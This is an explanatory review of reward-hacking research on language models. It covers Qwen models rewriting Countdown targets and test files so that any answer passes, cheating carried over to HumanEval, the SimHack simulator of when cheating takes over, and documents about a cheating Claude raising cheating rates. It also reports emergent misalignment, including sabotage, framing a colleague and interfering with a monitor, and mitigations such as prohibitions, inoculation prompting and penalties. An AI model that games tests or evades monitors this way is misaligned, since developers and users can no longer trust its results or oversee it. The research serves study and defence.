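Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, cheated by changing the problem. In one example, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tried three combinations, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and replaced the target with 175, a number it had reached. The original problem was solvable, since 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57. This looks as much like confusion as deliberate cheating, but the proxy reward is the same for both.

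Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on the cheating examples, nearly always changed the test so that it accepted any answer. It cheated in 96.3% of responses with greedy decoding and 85.0% with ordinary sampling, while the 3B model, which was not fine-tuned on them, cheated in about 60% with either. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught a particular exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. The examples did include changed tests, but the two models also differ in size. Testing the 3B model after fine-tuning it on the same examples would separate their effect from that of size.

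The team also tested whether cheating spread to HumanEval, the programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They then used a language model to identify cheating, such as returning memorised answers, among the solutions that passed the visible tests. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

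Over the two stages of training, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10–14%.

Because these exploits differed from those in training, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. But the new prompts were almost the same as the training prompts, with two files and a statement that only a passing test would earn a reward, so a habit tied to that kind of prompt could also explain the results.

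### When cheating takes over

Fine-tuned Countdown models that started with a cheating rate near zero could end up cheating almost never or almost always. *SimHack* examines what besides the starting rate affects cheating, using 325 training runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems. Each environment had one of two faults. Either the model could supply its own test function, or code could earn the full reward by passing only the examples shown in the problem.

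Cheating is counted as having taken over at the first training step where at least half of the sampled responses cheat. Models that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach this point. For the same starting model, the timing changed with the order of the problems, the number of samples per problem and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs. We therefore can't reliably predict when cheating will take over from the starting model alone, for example by multiplying a trigger's frequency by its conditional advantage.

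Sampling more attempts per problem could make the takeover happen earlier. In the text puzzles, larger groups made a rare behaviour harder to learn, but the total number of attempts was fixed. The main *SimHack* runs used 16 problems at every step, so raising the group size from 16 to 64 also quadrupled the attempts per step.

Cheating took over earlier when the easy problems came first than with many other orders. The paper suggests that this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where there are few correct responses to reinforce instead of the cheats.

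### Simulating a training run

*SimHack* also introduces a simulator that predicts the takeover step before a run begins. It represents the model only by the probabilities of three outcomes on each problem: a correct solution, a cheat or something else. A simulation goes like this:

1. Researchers sample the starting model many times on each problem to estimate the three probabilities.
2. The simulator takes the next problems in the planned order and draws random outcomes for them.
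3. It gives each outcome a GRPO-style advantage and updates the probabilities on all the problems.
4. It repeats the drawing and updating until the planned run ends, then starts again with new random draws to produce a range of takeover steps.

Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

Δₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηA)Δₜ + ηb,

where Δ is the change in an outcome's log-odds since the start and η follows the learning rate. A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. The simulator learns how to calculate them from real training runs. Cheating on one problem can therefore make cheating more likely on another, as happens when behaviours share parameters in a neural network.

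In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of the 0.6B model and predicted the results of eight training recipes for the 4B model. The predicted median takeover step was wrong by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which had a lower learning rate. This is probably because cheating rarely took over in those runs, and the researchers recorded any run without a takeover as reaching it at the last step. Without this recipe, the simulator still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

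The researchers then used it to choose four problem orders that should delay cheating. In real training, cheating took over 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the share of correct solutions before then was slightly higher.

All runs used Qwen3 models and problems from one LeetCode collection, and all eight recipes in the main test had the same fault. The simulator needs reference runs on the same problems, so these results don't show that it would work for another kind of task. In the environment where models could write their own tests, the researchers also counted correct code as cheating if it came with a harmful test function, so takeover there doesn't necessarily mean that half the solutions were wrong.

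### Reading about cheating

A model can also learn about exploits from text that describes them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated fictional documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. Some claimed that Claude always cheats when it can and others that it never does, but none contained an example of cheating. The team then continued pretraining several models on one kind of document or the other.

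The models then received tasks that could encourage cheating, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone. In the largest model, documents about a cheating Claude raised the cheating rate from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. So text can change a model's inclination to behave in a certain way without demonstrating the behaviour. However, the criteria were loose enough that an innocent response could count as cheating if it used too many superlatives.

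A stricter test used Python problems whose prompts showed the grading code, with comments pointing out its flaw, so all the models had the information they needed to cheat. Before this test, the team gave the models a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer format. The model trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of its responses and succeeded in 0.03%, while the model trained without documents tried in 0.02% and never succeeded.

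More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero. Without it, a 0.03% success rate would matter little to most users but could matter in reinforcement learning, because 100,000 responses would contain about 30 successful cheats. The researchers call their work preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than ordinary pretraining data would contain.

### Documents followed by reinforcement learning

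In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on real production coding tasks that had exploitable faults. The models first learned about the exploits from documents or the prompt. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the result as strong and consistent misbehaviour beyond coding, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training never directly rewarded the wider misbehaviour.

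Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with public models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. After training on about 70,000 generated documents that described three exploits, the models mentioned the exploits in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%.

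The models now had knowledge of the exploits, but before reinforcement learning they cheated at a very low rate when the prompt did not describe the exploits, while the original models never did. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning. Misbehaviour scores are averaged over several tests, and the last column gives the highest score the team lists for each condition.

| Source of knowledge | Olmo 3 models | GPT-OSS models | Highest misbehaviour score |
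|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that described the exploits and forbade them | Learned to cheat in most runs | Learned to cheat in most runs | 6.4% |
| Documents | Learned to cheat | Didn't learn to cheat | 12.8% |
| Both | Learned to cheat | Learned to cheat | 14.8% |

The two model families differed in prior training as well as design. The Olmo models in the document experiments were base models that the team had briefly trained on instructions, while OpenAI had already fully post-trained the GPT-OSS models. The documents may have had more influence on models without an established way of behaving.

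The wider misbehaviour also varied between tests. In the run that scored 14.8%, the model misbehaved 71% of the time on a test in which it could frame a colleague, but at most 10.5% of the time on the other tests the team lists. Some of the misbehaviour had other causes. The documents alone raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning, and Olmo 7B became slightly worse even when the team removed the faults from the coding tasks. In the combined condition, GPT-OSS-120B's score went down.

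### Reinforcement learning without documents

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding tasks with different faults. They ordered the tasks to encourage exploration and gave the models no documents or prompts about the exploits. Both models still found exploits and learned to use them.

GPT-OSS-120B had failed to learn cheating in the UK institute's document experiment. For this model, reading about exploits was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for training to make cheating common. The two teams used very different tasks and training methods, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

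Cheating spread to some new tasks, including a chess environment, but the models often tried one exploit and gave up. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model with a strong, general drive to seek reward should look for exploits in most environments that have them. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks and only a slight preference for using them.

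They also found almost no wider misbehaviour. Scores on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues were close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor in both cases.

Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations for the difference from the earlier studies:

- These models might be hard to misalign. But both became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, so they aren't immune.
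- Documents might teach a model to associate cheating with a malicious character. But both earlier teams also found some wider misbehaviour when the knowledge came only from a prompt.
- Varied exploits might teach separate tricks, while a few that always work might teach the model that it is a cheater. The researchers concede that this explanation is after the fact.
- The training might have been too weak. Kimi was hard to train, and GPT-OSS-120B began to produce random tokens late in its run.

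The evidence isn't enough to choose between these. Learning to cheat on tests doesn't always make a model misbehave elsewhere, but a negative result from two models and mostly software tasks can't show that longer or more varied training would be safe.

### Asking a model to look for exploits

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* more directly separates a model's inclination to cheat from its ability to do so. The non-profit built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. It fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13, with and without an explicit request to look for exploits.

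When asked to exploit the faults, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both did so in about 35% of cases. Without the request, GPT-OSS did so in about 25% and Qwen in fewer than 5%. If the request makes a model fully willing to cheat, the 35% measures how often it can find an exploit. On that assumption, GPT-OSS cheated unasked in about 70% of the cases where it could, and Qwen in less than 15%. This separation of ability from willingness is rough, because the model also learns from the request that an exploit may exist.

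Qwen rarely cheats unless asked to, so training without that request would have few cheats to reinforce. EleutherAI ran its reinforcement learning mainly on smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheats were honest solutions with bugs that the weak tests missed.

Yet Qwen3 models readily learned to cheat in *SimHack*. The number of exploits may explain the difference. When a single exploit works on every problem, each success reinforces the same behavior. With 26 kinds of faulty checker, what the model learns from one success may not help on the next problem.

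### Forbidding or requesting exploits

Prompts can change how often a model cheats, even without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed exploits in text games and tested five recent models. Explicitly forbidding exploits lowered all five models' cheating rates, but some cheating remained. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning had little effect. Most cheated more on harder games, as o4-mini had when it couldn't solve a Countdown problem.

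During training, the reward can teach a model to cheat even when the prompt forbids it. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six instructions about cheating, ranging from a prohibition to a request. The model learned to cheat with all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded prohibition partway through training, after their models had learned to cheat. The cheating rate fell briefly and then recovered, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the prohibition.

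Khalifa and colleagues had more success in limiting cheating. They added a prohibition on cheating to the prompts for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and cheating stayed below 20%. This model rarely cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, so the prohibition may have kept exploits too rare for training to reinforce. But the prohibition also made the model worse at solving the tasks honestly. The true reward settled at about 40% with a mild prohibition and fell to zero with a stricter one.

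In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model to cheat the tests during training and remove this instruction afterwards. The aim is for the model to learn to cheat only when asked. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the model cheated nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. Anthropic reports a similar result from fine-tuning on demonstrations of cheating paired with prompts that asked for it. The method depends on the model following instructions, since whether it cheats has to depend on whether the prompt asks it to.

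The drawback is that a model that cheats gets no practice at solving the problem. In the Countdown experiment, the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered. The UK institute's results with inoculation prompting were also less clear than those of MacDiarmid and colleagues.

Penalizing cheating did less harm to honest work. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three values brought cheating below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept improving.

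A penalized cheat still gets a higher reward than a failure. If one response in a group of eight cheats and the other seven fail, the cheat's advantage is positive for all three values of p. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, that advantage is √7 whatever p is, again ignoring the format reward. The penalty can reverse the direction of the update only when some honest responses succeed. For example, with p = 0.5 and a group of four correct solutions, one cheat and three failures, the mean reward is 0.5625 and the cheat's advantage is −0.0625, compared with +0.375 without the penalty. The penalty therefore works best when the model can already solve a good share of the problems.

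It also requires a way to detect cheating. In the Countdown task, a model can cheat successfully only by altering the test or the original problem, so a program can detect this by comparing the returned files with the originals. The same comparison can miss a solution that contains memorised answers, because it may leave every test file unchanged. Anthropic says reward hacking becomes harder to monitor and reduce as models advance, and that it is repairing or removing training environments that encourage misbehaviour.
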